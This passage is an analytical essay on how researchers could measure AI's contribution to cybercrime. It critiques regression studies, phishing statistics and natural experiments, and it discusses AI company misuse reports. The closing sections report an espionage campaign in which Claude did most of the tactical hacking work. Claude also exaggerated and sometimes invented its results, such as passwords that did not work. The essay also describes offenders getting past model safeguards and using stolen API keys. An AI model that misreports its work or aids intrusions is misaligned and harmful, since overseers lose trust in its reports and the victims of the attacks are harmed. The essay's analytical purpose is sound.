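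A later event can also distort the equation's estimates. If reports stayed at 1,000 until nine weeks after ChatGPT's release and then rose to 1,700, the equation would give an immediate jump of about 230 followed by an increase of 15 reports every week. This would look like criminals gradually adopting the technology, although the only change was a single step in February. A simple check, which Luu and Samuel do not report doing, is to move the break to other dates and see whether the jump is just as large.

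Seasonal patterns may also distort the estimate. The AbuseIPDB data begin in January 2022, so the period before ChatGPT includes no December. If spam or break-in attempts rise every year around the holidays, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include the first such rise.

#### Where the crypto reports came from

The Chainabuse data begin more than 16 months before the site's public launch, which TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022) dates to 18 May 2022. The announcement says the site opened with hundreds of reports, but Luu and Samuel's fitted trend implies almost 49,000 before the launch.

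These early reports probably came from another website, Bitcoinabuse.com. In October 2023, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired the site and combined all of its past reports with Chainabuse's. Luu and Samuel's data end one day before the announcement, so they may well have downloaded the combined records.

If so, the series counts reports to one site at first and to two sites later. When ChatGPT came out, the second site, Chainabuse, was six months old and still attracting users and partners. Reports would have risen as more people heard of it, even if the number of scams hadn't changed.

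The totals do not match either. Ordinary least squares fits this kind of equation so that the fitted values add up to the same total as the data. Luu and Samuel's estimates add up to about 163,000 reports, not the stated 281,115. They may have removed some reports before fitting the equation, but they do not explain the difference. For AbuseIPDB, the same calculation comes within about 2% of the stated total.

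#### The stationarity test

Luu and Samuel first checked whether their data behaved like random walks, because of the danger that Granger and Newbold demonstrated. They used the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, in which a result below roughly −2.9 is evidence against a random walk at the usual 5% level.

The AbuseIPDB result was −4.968, which passes easily. For Chainabuse, they report +14.531 and describe it as strong evidence that the series is stationary, meaning that its average and variability stay the same over time, but a positive result isn't evidence of that. They also give a p-value below 0.001, so they may have left out a minus sign, but −14.5 would be surprisingly extreme for weekly counts that depend as heavily on the previous week's count as these do.

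The sign matters because Luu and Samuel relied on this test when they decided to analyse levels instead of changes. Their conclusion is also odd because they later report a significant upward trend in scam reports and then a jump of 76%, so the average did not stay the same.

#### An effect within days

β₂ measures an immediate change, but criminals would have needed time to discover ChatGPT, find a use for it and launch attacks. ChatGPT had about a million users in early December 2022, most of them presumably not criminals. The estimated jump in reported addresses was larger than the number of people who had tried the product.

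It is also unclear how an early chatbot would produce so many malicious addresses. Many of the addresses behind spam and break-in attempts belong to infected computers, and better writing does not infect more computers. AbuseIPDB may instead have gained some large new reporters. Companies can connect their security systems to the site, so a few new connections could add a huge number of reports overnight.

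#### Luu and Samuel's own checks

The paper has some strengths. Luu and Samuel used data from two independent websites, and both series jumped. They also repeated the analysis with ARIMA models, which allow one week's count to depend on the previous week's, and controlled for the price of Bitcoin in the crypto data.

The jumps remained after these checks, but the jump in scam reports became much less certain. The new estimate was 700 extra reports a week, with a 95% confidence interval from 58 to 1,342. The continuing rise after the release was no longer statistically significant. Luu and Samuel nevertheless describe the increase in crypto scams as sustained.

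The ARIMA results also show that the data contain little independent information. In the crypto model, the correlation between one week's unexplained variation and the next week's is about 0.65. At that correlation, an average estimated from 145 weeks of data is about as precise as one estimated from 31 independent weeks.

For AbuseIPDB, the ARIMA table lists the same four main estimates as the original analysis, to every printed digit, which would be unusual for a different model. Another row in the table lists a test statistic of 4.917, but its coefficient of 0.6032 and standard error of 0.070 imply 8.6. These may be copying errors, but they make it harder to rely on the check.

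None of this rules out an effect of ChatGPT. The number of reports on both sites probably rose around the end of 2022. But FTX also collapsed around then, and Chainabuse was growing, and Luu and Samuel's method cannot separate the effects of these events from any effect of ChatGPT.

### Phishing counts after the same release

Security companies that looked for an effect of ChatGPT in their own data reached very different conclusions. SlashNext, an email security company, recorded a 1,265% rise in phishing emails between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) quotes the company's chief executive, Patrick Harr, as saying that the timing "is not a coincidence".

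Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, saw little change in the number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users. Kahn (2023), in *ChatGPT lets scammers craft emails that are so convincing*, reports that another company, Abnormal, had not seen an increase in business email fraud either.

The two periods barely overlap, so both companies could be right. Phishing could have stayed flat in December and grown rapidly afterwards, which would fit the idea that criminals needed time to adopt ChatGPT. But Darktrace's flat count fits badly with Luu and Samuel's result, since they report a jump in those same weeks.

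SlashNext's figure is hard to reconcile with other data from 2023. A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as many emails, but losses reported to the FBI grew by 21% that year, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count dropped after Freenom closed. The extra emails could have had little effect on losses if filters blocked nearly all of them. SlashNext's count could also have risen because the company gained customers or improved its detection, and Harr's argument from timing doesn't rule this out.

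Darktrace did find that the share of phishing emails with malicious links fell from 22% to 14%, and that the emails' average linguistic complexity rose by 17%. The company's working theory was that criminals had started using ChatGPT to write messages convincing enough to work without a link.

This is better evidence than a total because the theory predicts a specific change in style that new customers would not obviously cause. But the data cover only one month at one company, and December emails may differ from those of other months.

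### What else changed

To isolate AI's effect on these trends, an analyst would have to account for several other large changes, some of which raised losses and some of which reduced them.

Cryptocurrency is probably the most important confounder. In 2025, it was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, or 54% of the total. Higher cryptocurrency prices could increase crime by attracting inexperienced investors and making each theft more valuable. They also raise recorded losses directly, since a stolen bitcoin counts for twice as many dollars if its price has doubled.

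But cryptocurrency prices alone don't explain the trend. Bitcoin lost more than half its value in 2022, the same year crypto investment fraud nearly tripled. In Luu and Samuel's model, Bitcoin's price had no detectable effect on scam reports. The spread of cryptocurrency as a way to move stolen money may have mattered more, but it can't explain the whole trend either, because losses that didn't involve cryptocurrency rose 31% in 2025, compared with 22% for losses that did.

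Scam centres also expanded over these years. According to the FBI, forced-labour operations in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all reported losses. A scam centre that doubles its workforce can talk to twice as many victims without any AI. If it also gives its workers a translation tool, the extra losses come from both changes, and researchers cannot tell from a national total how much each contributed.

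By contrast, police action helped reduce crime. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* describes an operation against LockBit and says that free decryption keys had spared ransomware victims over $800 million in payments since 2022. The FBI also helped police in India make more than 215 arrests at fraudulent call centres in 2024, eight times as many as the year before.

Losses from the two types of fraud that the FBI associates with these call centres still grew in 2025, by 46% for fake technical support and 97% for impersonation of government officials. The totals don't show whether the arrests had little effect or whether losses would have grown even faster without them.

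Defenders also got better at stopping fraud in progress. In 2024, the FBI warned 4,323 people that they were victims of crypto investment fraud, and 76% of them had not realised it. The agency estimates that the warnings saved them $286 million. It also worked with banks to freeze $562 million of the $848 million that criminals tried to steal in about 3,000 other cases. The money saved and frozen equals about 5% of the losses reported that year, and excludes fraud that banks and email filters stopped on their own.

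These factors work in opposite directions, so an analyst can't tell whether the raw trend overstates or understates AI's effect. Adding them all to a regression would not help much, because there are only seven yearly totals from 2019 to 2025, and a regression with a constant and any six explanatory variables would fit them perfectly.

### Arguing from the absence of a crime wave

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They argue that if AI greatly helped criminals, there would have been an obvious wave of AI crime by now. Since nobody can point to one, they conclude that the uplift must be small.

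The argument has some merit. Lukošiūtė and Swanda used a version of it when they noted that phishing complaints did not rise notably in 2023. There is also a plausible reason why AI might not have helped criminals much. Evan Reiser, Abnormal's chief executive, told Kahn that they tend to use whatever method takes the least effort: "You can send silly, stupid emails and make millions of dollars."

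The absence of a crime wave in the statistics is stronger evidence against a large AI effect the more likely the statistics would be to show one. Suppose someone initially considers it equally likely that AI has increased cybercrime tenfold or hardly at all. Suppose also that the chance of unremarkable crime figures is 90% if AI had hardly any effect and 1% if it increased cybercrime tenfold. After seeing unremarkable figures, this person should put the probability of a tenfold increase at about 1%.

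If the alternative is instead a 20% increase, the chance of unremarkable figures would still be perhaps 80%, because ordinary changes in reporting and policing could easily hide an increase of that size. The probability of the 20% increase would therefore fall only from 50% to 47%. The absence of a visible crime wave is strong evidence against an enormous effect but almost no evidence against a moderate one.

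Hidden AI use and better defences, both discussed earlier, could also explain why no crime wave has appeared. Criminals may also have used AI to save work instead of stealing more. A gang that needs half as many people to write its messages may still steal the same amount of money. There would then be no misuse uplift yet, but the gang could later use the spare workers to run more scams.

The argument is especially weak for rare disasters. Four years without an AI-enabled attack on the scale of a national blackout would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average rate of up to 0.75 such attacks a year. Even that limit assumes a constant risk, but offenders in 2023 had much weaker models than offenders in 2026, so data from the early years provide little evidence about what the newer models make possible.

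### Incidents per unit of AI use

A rising number of AI incidents could also just mean that more people use AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust for this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI systems. They compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use, aiming for an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

The incident index is the average of four series:

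- incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories and volunteers
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports to NCMEC
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to NCMEC
- lawsuits that involve generative AI

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues scaled each series to equal 1 in its first year, usually 2023.

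By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn, the fall was between 69% and 89%. The fall also held in all but one of the 36 versions that left out two series.

They take this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable. The index doesn't measure crime, so this doesn't show that misuse uplift has fallen. For example, the lawsuits include copyright disputes, and the company figures include harmful content that moderators removed before it did any damage. The company figures also rise when companies get better at catching misuse.

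The rate of misuse per use is a poor guide to the amount of crime. Suppose criminals use a chatbot for 100 frauds in one year and 377 two years later, while total use grows 19-fold because office workers have started using it to summarise meetings. Fraud per use falls by 80%, but there are 277 more frauds a year. Deaths per mile is a sensible measure for roads because every extra mile driven adds some risk of a crash, whereas summarising a meeting adds no risk of fraud.

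The result also depends more on the choice of series than its stability suggests. The one exception among the 36 versions uses only the companies' figures, leaving out the incident database and the lawsuits, and it shows a sharp rise in incidents per use. Trout and colleagues are probably right to attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, but the companies' figures are also the most closely related to misuse.

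The comparison with the fewest such problems uses only OpenAI's figures. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. That drop could be real or result from a change in how OpenAI looks for violations.

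## Comparisons that could isolate AI's effect without an experiment

Luu and Samuel could not separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of FTX's collapse, because both events affected everyone at about the same time. A comparison group helps when AI reaches only one of two groups and everything else affects both. Economists call this a natural experiment if no researcher arranged it. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that researchers often use natural experiments when a controlled experiment would be unethical or impractical, as giving chatbots to active fraudsters would be.

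A comparison group can greatly reduce the estimated size of an effect. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) tracked visits that reached web pages through ChatGPT. Between January and May 2026, visits to pages optimised for chatbots grew 6.1-fold, but visits to the comparison pages also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was sending more people to websites in general. Relative to the comparison pages, visits to the optimised pages therefore grew only 1.75-fold.

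This method is called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in one country and not in its neighbour.

| | Scams per month before | Scams per month after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with the chatbot | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Country without it | 400 | 480 | +80 |

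Suppose monthly scams rise from 200 to 300 in a country exposed to AI, and from 400 to 480 in a neighbour used for comparison. If the exposed country would otherwise have had the same absolute increase as its neighbour, the estimated effect is 100 − 80 = 20 scams a month. If it would have had the same percentage increase, 20%, it would have reached 240, and the estimated effect is 60. Percentages usually make more sense for places of different sizes, but researchers should choose between the two methods before they see the results.

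Both versions assume the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. The web pages did not. The optimised pages received 0.95 times as many visits as the others in July 2025 and 4.67 times as many by January 2026, before the period the estimate covers. Their relative visits grew faster before January than after it, so the estimate of 1.75 may reflect the continuation of an older trend.

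The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do with words it uses about as often, but acknowledges that ChatGPT might shift all language, including the comparison words. With crime, offenders may move between the two groups. If a gang carries out 20 scams in the exposed country instead of the neighbouring one, the formula gives an effect of 40 scams, even though total crime hasn't changed.

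No published study appears to have used an AI outage, ban or withdrawal to measure crime. Researchers have made a similar comparison using Craigslist, a classified-advertising site that reached different American cities in different years. In *The impact of the online marketplace on fraud*, Antonoudi, Seay and colleagues found that Craigslist's presence was associated with 11% to 23% fewer fraud arrests. But arrests are a poor measure of fraud. If Craigslist moved fraud online, where police find it harder to identify offenders, arrests could have fallen while fraud rose.

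### Service outages

An outage temporarily takes ChatGPT away from people who rely on it, but leaves in place most other things that changed around the time of its release. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that used outages to help isolate ChatGPT's effect. Small investors' trades began to follow the signals an AI would extract from company news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped following them during outages.

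Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), trading volume fell during outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. The larger drop for those companies strengthens the evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT, since they have most use for a chatbot when there is news to read.

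The closest criminal equivalent is probably a romance scammer who uses a chatbot to translate a live conversation. A dating site could count the messages per hour from accounts it later removed for fraud, and compare hours when the chatbot was down with the same hours in other weeks. Scammers who write in their own language could serve as the comparison group.

Police complaints would be no use here, because a victim may complain months after the conversation, which would hide any effect of a three-hour outage. Mass phishing is also unsuitable, since a gang can write its emails before an outage and send them during it.

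Even studies of stock trades, which have exact timestamps, have few outages to work with. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Scammers can also switch to another chatbot during an outage. A paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, summarised in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), partly addresses this by including outages at Claude and Gemini, but none of these outages would affect an offender running an open-weight model on his own computer.

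Outages can also cause crime. Security Arsenal, a security company, says fake "status update" emails impersonating the affected provider appear within hours of a major outage. Some security teams use ChatGPT to sort alerts, so defenders lose access to it too. The total count of phishing could therefore rise during an outage even if AI normally helps phishers.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study lawful work. Its sample was more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and it compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. To avoid the Easter holiday, it covered only four working days before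 the ban began and four after.

The ban had no significant effect on Italian programmers' overall output, although they became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task). Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just distracting them. If ChatGPT affected novice hackers the same way in 2023, their misuse uplift was negative.

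Kreitmeir and Raschky checked that the groups had moved in parallel before the ban. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis for dates without a ban, and found no similar pattern in the previous week or the week before Easter 2022. Removing each comparison country in turn did not change the results much.

Yet the first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a sizable but short-lived fall in output. The same researchers reached quite different conclusions about the same ban, even though their data recorded every action to the second and was better than any crime data anyone has.

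*Beyond Code* (2025) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using programmers in France and Portugal as the comparison group. It also covered the weeks after Italy lifted the ban, which provides a second test because an effect of losing ChatGPT should reverse when access returns.

For crime, the exposed group would be offenders in Italy. Counting Italian victims would be misleading because many of their scammers work abroad and kept their access. Offenders in Italy could also get around the ban with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped after the ban, and criminals probably already had VPNs. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also stayed available.

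Together, these leaks shrink the effect that would show up in Italian crime reports. Suppose 30% of offenders in Italy used ChatGPT, it let them commit 20% more crimes, and half of them got around the ban. For every 100 crimes that all offenders in Italy would commit without ChatGPT, they would commit 106 with it and 103 during the ban, a fall of about 3%. If a quarter of the scams that reach Italians come from Italy, reports from Italian victims would fall by 0.7%. The ban also lasted only about four weeks, and many of the scams reported in those weeks had begun before it.

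### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If enforced literally, the order would have created a natural experiment, with Americans as the comparison group. But Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so it withdrew the models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

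The exposed group would be offenders who had got past the models' safeguards, and they had hardly any time to do so. Asia Times reports that the models came out only three days before the withdrawal. A researcher could count newly exploited software flaws, using password theft as a comparison, but an attack prepared in June might not be discovered until autumn.

Substitutes are an even larger problem, because the comparison measures what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 add beyond the next-best model rather than the effect of AI as a whole. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models remained available and that GPT-5.5 could match the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic was arguing against the order at the time, and Rozenshtein reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks described the danger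 as far more serious. If Anthropic was right, crime would hardly have changed during the withdrawal, even if AI were causing a great deal of it.

Anthropic could still learn something about substitution from its own records, since it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days. It could check how many of the accounts it had flagged for misuse continued with an older Claude model.

### Languages that used to protect their speakers

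Differences between languages last much longer than an outage or a ban. Scammers have always had plenty of English text to copy, but few could write convincing Icelandic. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) mentions an Icelandic organisation that never worried about phishing until AI could write Icelandic. If AI removed the language barrier, phishing should have grown faster in Icelandic than in English.

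In Iceland, though, much of the language barrier was gone before ChatGPT existed. The Press Herald reported in 2019 that translation apps had become good at Icelandic around 2018, and that one large bank was seeing about six times as many online fraud cases as a year earlier. The government had also just lifted limits on sending money abroad, which could also explain the increase. Translation apps can substitute for chatbots elsewhere too. BetaNews' *Automated translation services help deliver BEC attacks* describes two gangs that ran email fraud in at least 13 languages, including Estonian, using tools like Google Translate.

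Fraud losses in Estonia tripled to €29 million in 2025. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from the state's cyber security agency, RIA, says that the language barrier collapsed that year. AI could have caused this, but so could the hiring of Estonian speakers by foreign call centres, which RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* describes. BB.LV's *Consciously deceiving their own* (2026) describes an advertisement offering such recruits up to €5,000 a week.

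RIA says that real people had made the scam calls so far, while AI wrote phishing messages and websites. In ERR News' *Phone scammers using Estonian numbers, building trust to target victims*, however, Estonian police warned that scammers were using AI to make calls in Estonian. The advertisements for callers are hard to explain if AI could already make the calls well. Either way, comparing total losses from scams in Estonian and English would attribute losses caused by the recruits to AI.

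The Japanese case has a similar problem. Proofpoint found that more than 80% of the scam emails it analysed in May 2025 targeted Japanese speakers, and one of its staff credited generative AI with breaking the language barrier. But The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that the worldwide volume of such emails began rising sharply around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. The largest jump came in 2025, when chatbots had already been writing good Japanese for some time. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* points to a more specific cause, a ready-made phishing kit popular with Chinese-speaking criminals.

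### A full design for phishing by language

A large email provider could run a much better test than any of these cases provides. It would follow the same mailboxes from 2020 to 2026, in perhaps 30 languages, and count the passwords stolen through phishing emails each month. Its own records would date each theft, which avoids most of the delay in complaints, and would not depend on who complains. Scientific American's *Cybercrime Security Gap Leaves People Who Aren’t Proficient in English Poorly Protected* notes that language is often a barrier for people in the United States who are dealing with cybercrime.

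The provider should run one phishing detector over all the stored emails and have native speakers check a sample, because detectors' error rates differ between languages. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of genuine emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10.0% and 12.9%.

Next, native speakers would rate emails written by the best translation app or chatbot available in each month, without knowing which tool wrote them. This gives each language a fluency score from 0 to 1, and the researchers would fix the scores before looking at any thefts. The equation is:

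ln(Yₗₜ) = aₗ + mₜ + β × Fₗₜ + εₗₜ

Yₗₜ is the number of stolen passwords per 100,000 mailboxes in language l and month t. The term aₗ accounts for permanent differences between languages, and mₜ for anything that affects all languages in the same month, such as a new kind of login check. Fₗₜ is the fluency score, β is the effect of fluency, and εₗₜ is the unexplained variation.

Suppose thefts rise from 50 to 60 in English, where fluency improves by 0.1, and from 20 to 36 in Estonian, where it improves by 0.5. Without the extra 0.4 improvement, Estonian thefts would have grown by 20% like the English ones, to 24. The actual figure is 1.5 times that, so β = ln(1.5) / 0.4, or about 1.

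Three checks would show whether to believe this:

- **Placebo dates.** The researchers pretend that the improvements in fluency came a year or two earlier. If the false dates also produce a β near 1, Estonian thefts were already catching up for some other reason.
- **A crime that fluency should not affect.** Software that guesses passwords needs no Estonian. If successful guessing also grew 1.4 times as much in Estonian mailboxes as in English ones, criminals had probably turned their attention to Estonia in general. Only 1.5 / 1.4 = 1.07 would be left, an increase of 7% instead of 50%.
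- **Larger effects where exposure is greater.** A language whose fluency improved by 0.3 should have about 22% more thefts than the English trend predicts. If thefts rose just as much in languages where fluency barely changed, fluency was not the cause.

The researchers should also re-estimate the effect with each language left out in turn, because a single phishing kit could account for the whole effect seen in Japanese. The same gangs send many of the emails, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of languages (30) than to the number of emails (30 million), and the estimate is less precise than the email count suggests.

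This design measures only the uplift from overcoming language barriers. If AI helped phishers equally in every language, for example by building fake websites faster, mₜ would absorb the effect and β would be zero.

A finding of no effect would count against language uplift only if offenders had used the new tools, so the researchers would first have to find that real phishing emails in Estonian had become more fluent. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found a similar pattern in lawful writing. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful.

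Suppose Estonian phishing became as fluent as English phishing, and this raised the number of stolen passwords by an estimated 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6% to 8%. That would be good evidence against a 20% increase from better Estonian. If the interval ran from −30% to 45%, the same estimate would be almost no evidence against an increase of that size.

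## Identifying AI's part in individual attacks

Investigators can start from a single attack and ask whether the attackers used AI, what they used it for, and whether the attack would have happened without it. Comparing languages, or hours with and without an AI outage, instead estimates AI's effect on many crimes at once.

Suppose a gang locks a hospital's files, and investigators find that a chatbot translated the ransom note. The gang used AI, but it would almost certainly have carried out the attack without it, using a clumsier note. If AI instead found the software flaw that let the gang in, the attack might have depended on AI, or the gang might also have had a stolen password. Investigators may never learn which, so they may not know whether the attack belongs in the attributable share. The MIT working paper that labelled whole ransomware gangs as AI users did not establish that any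 particular attack involved AI, let alone that it depended on AI.

### Malware and logs left behind

After a break-in, investigators can study the malware the attackers left and the logs from the victim's computers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the signs of AI they may find. A program called LAMEHUG contacts a language model during an attack to get new code, so anyone who takes the program apart can see that it uses AI. Logs may record actions that come faster than a person could act. Occasionally investigators reach the attackers' own systems and learn much more. The security company Check Point monitored those behind malware called VoidLink and found documents and code that let it reconstruct how and when the developer had used AI.

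The uses of AI that leave the clearest traces may not be the ones that help attackers most. Bengio and colleagues describe malware that contacts an AI service as experimental and easy to disrupt, since the AI company can suspend the attacker's account. Someone who asks a chatbot for code and puts it into an ordinary program may leave no sign of AI, even if they couldn't have written the program themselves.

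Actions faster than a human could perform are evidence of automation but not necessarily of a language model, because attackers have used automatic scanning software for decades.

Investigators can also look at the style of the code. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes a phishing campaign against American organisations that Microsoft detected in August 2025. Microsoft's AI tool listed five signs that a language model had written part of the code, including overly descriptive names and a needlessly elaborate structure. But some human programmers write like that, and one who does would probably produce several of the signs at once, so together they are weaker evidence than five independent signs would be.

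Most attacks are never investigated in enough detail to show whether AI was used. Usually only the victim and perhaps a hired security company have the evidence, and *How Durable is Our Visibility* cites a US Justice Department figure that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. If investigators examined a fifth of those cases closely enough to notice AI, they would have evidence on 3% of attacks. Attacks on large companies and attacks that caused expensive damage would probably be overrepresented in that sample.

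### AI companies' usage records

A company that runs a model can see what its users asked for and how the model responded. No other source has such direct evidence of whether attackers used AI and what they used it for.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic employees, is the largest published analysis of such records. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hacking methods that Murray and colleagues used in their risk models. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 attacker aims listed in the catalogue.

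| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these offenders used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it to make decisions once inside a network. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the most skilled offenders used about 20 on average and the least skilled about 16, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to skill.

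Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the offender seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

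The score does not measure damage. An offender who builds working malware with Claude can score highly even if nobody knows whether he ever used it, and Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. They designed the score to help defenders notice dangerous accounts early. It suits that purpose, but a rise in scores does not show that more attacks are succeeding.

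The rise could also come partly from better detection, as they acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 offenders use Claude in each half-year, and 400 of them are medium risk or higher. In the first half-year, Anthropic catches and documents 120 of those 400 and 240 of the other 600, so 33% of its sample is medium risk or higher. In the second, better detectors catch 300 of the 400 and still 240 of the others. The share in the sample rises to 56%, although the share among all offenders is still 40%.

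In this example, detection of risky accounts had to improve by a factor of 2.5 while detection of the others stayed the same. That is a large change for half a year, so at least some of the real increase probably reflects a change in what offenders were doing. Their requests changed in the same direction, with looking up accounts inside a victim's network becoming 8.9% more common and phishing 8.6% less common. But these figures come from the same sample, so a change in detection could have affected them too.

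Guru and colleagues also conclude that more offenders are using AI. The data are much weaker evidence for this, because the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic could describe in enough detail, and one offender can open several accounts.

#### The cases Anthropic selects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical misuse, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The company does try to assess uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

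One of the offenders was a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Another operation stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic links that theft to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group that was breaking into governments long before chatbots existed. In a third case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

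Anthropic argues that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people. This argument is most convincing for the lone activist. Midnight Blizzard already had skilled people, and ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, so both might have carried out similar attacks without AI, perhaps more slowly or against fewer victims. Anthropic reports that one breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft, but we can't count that as uplift without knowing how long the same people took before they had AI.

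Usage records also have gaps. Each company's records cover only its own models, and they often end when the offender takes the model's output elsewhere. Some offenders steal API keys, the codes that give a customer's software paid access to a model. The activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. The companies also decide what to publish, and may prefer cases that make their models look powerful or their security teams look effective.

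### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected an operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded.

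Anthropic's 2025 report "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

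CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collected reactions from security experts. (It also mistakenly gave 30, the number of organisations targeted, as the minimum number breached.) Kevin Beaumont, who had dismissed the MIT ransomware paper, complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attackers. Without them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the mapping study, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately.

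Beaumont also said that the attackers' techniques were all off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which could have been done with ordinary tools.

Easterly's point limits what the 80% to 90% figure can show. Suppose the operation consisted of 1,000 tasks and Claude did 850 of them. If ordinary software could have done 600 of those with no extra human effort, AI made a difference to 250 tasks, or 25% of the total. Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools. The estimate also covers the tactical work but apparently not the construction of the system that directed Claude. People built that system themselves, and Klein called this the hardest part.

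Klein thought that without AI the work would have taken a team of about ten people. This is an expert's guess, but it is more useful than the percentage because it compares the operation with one that didn't use AI. A state intelligence service can presumably find ten hackers, so this campaign might well have happened anyway. The uplift would then depend on what the service did with the people it no longer needed.

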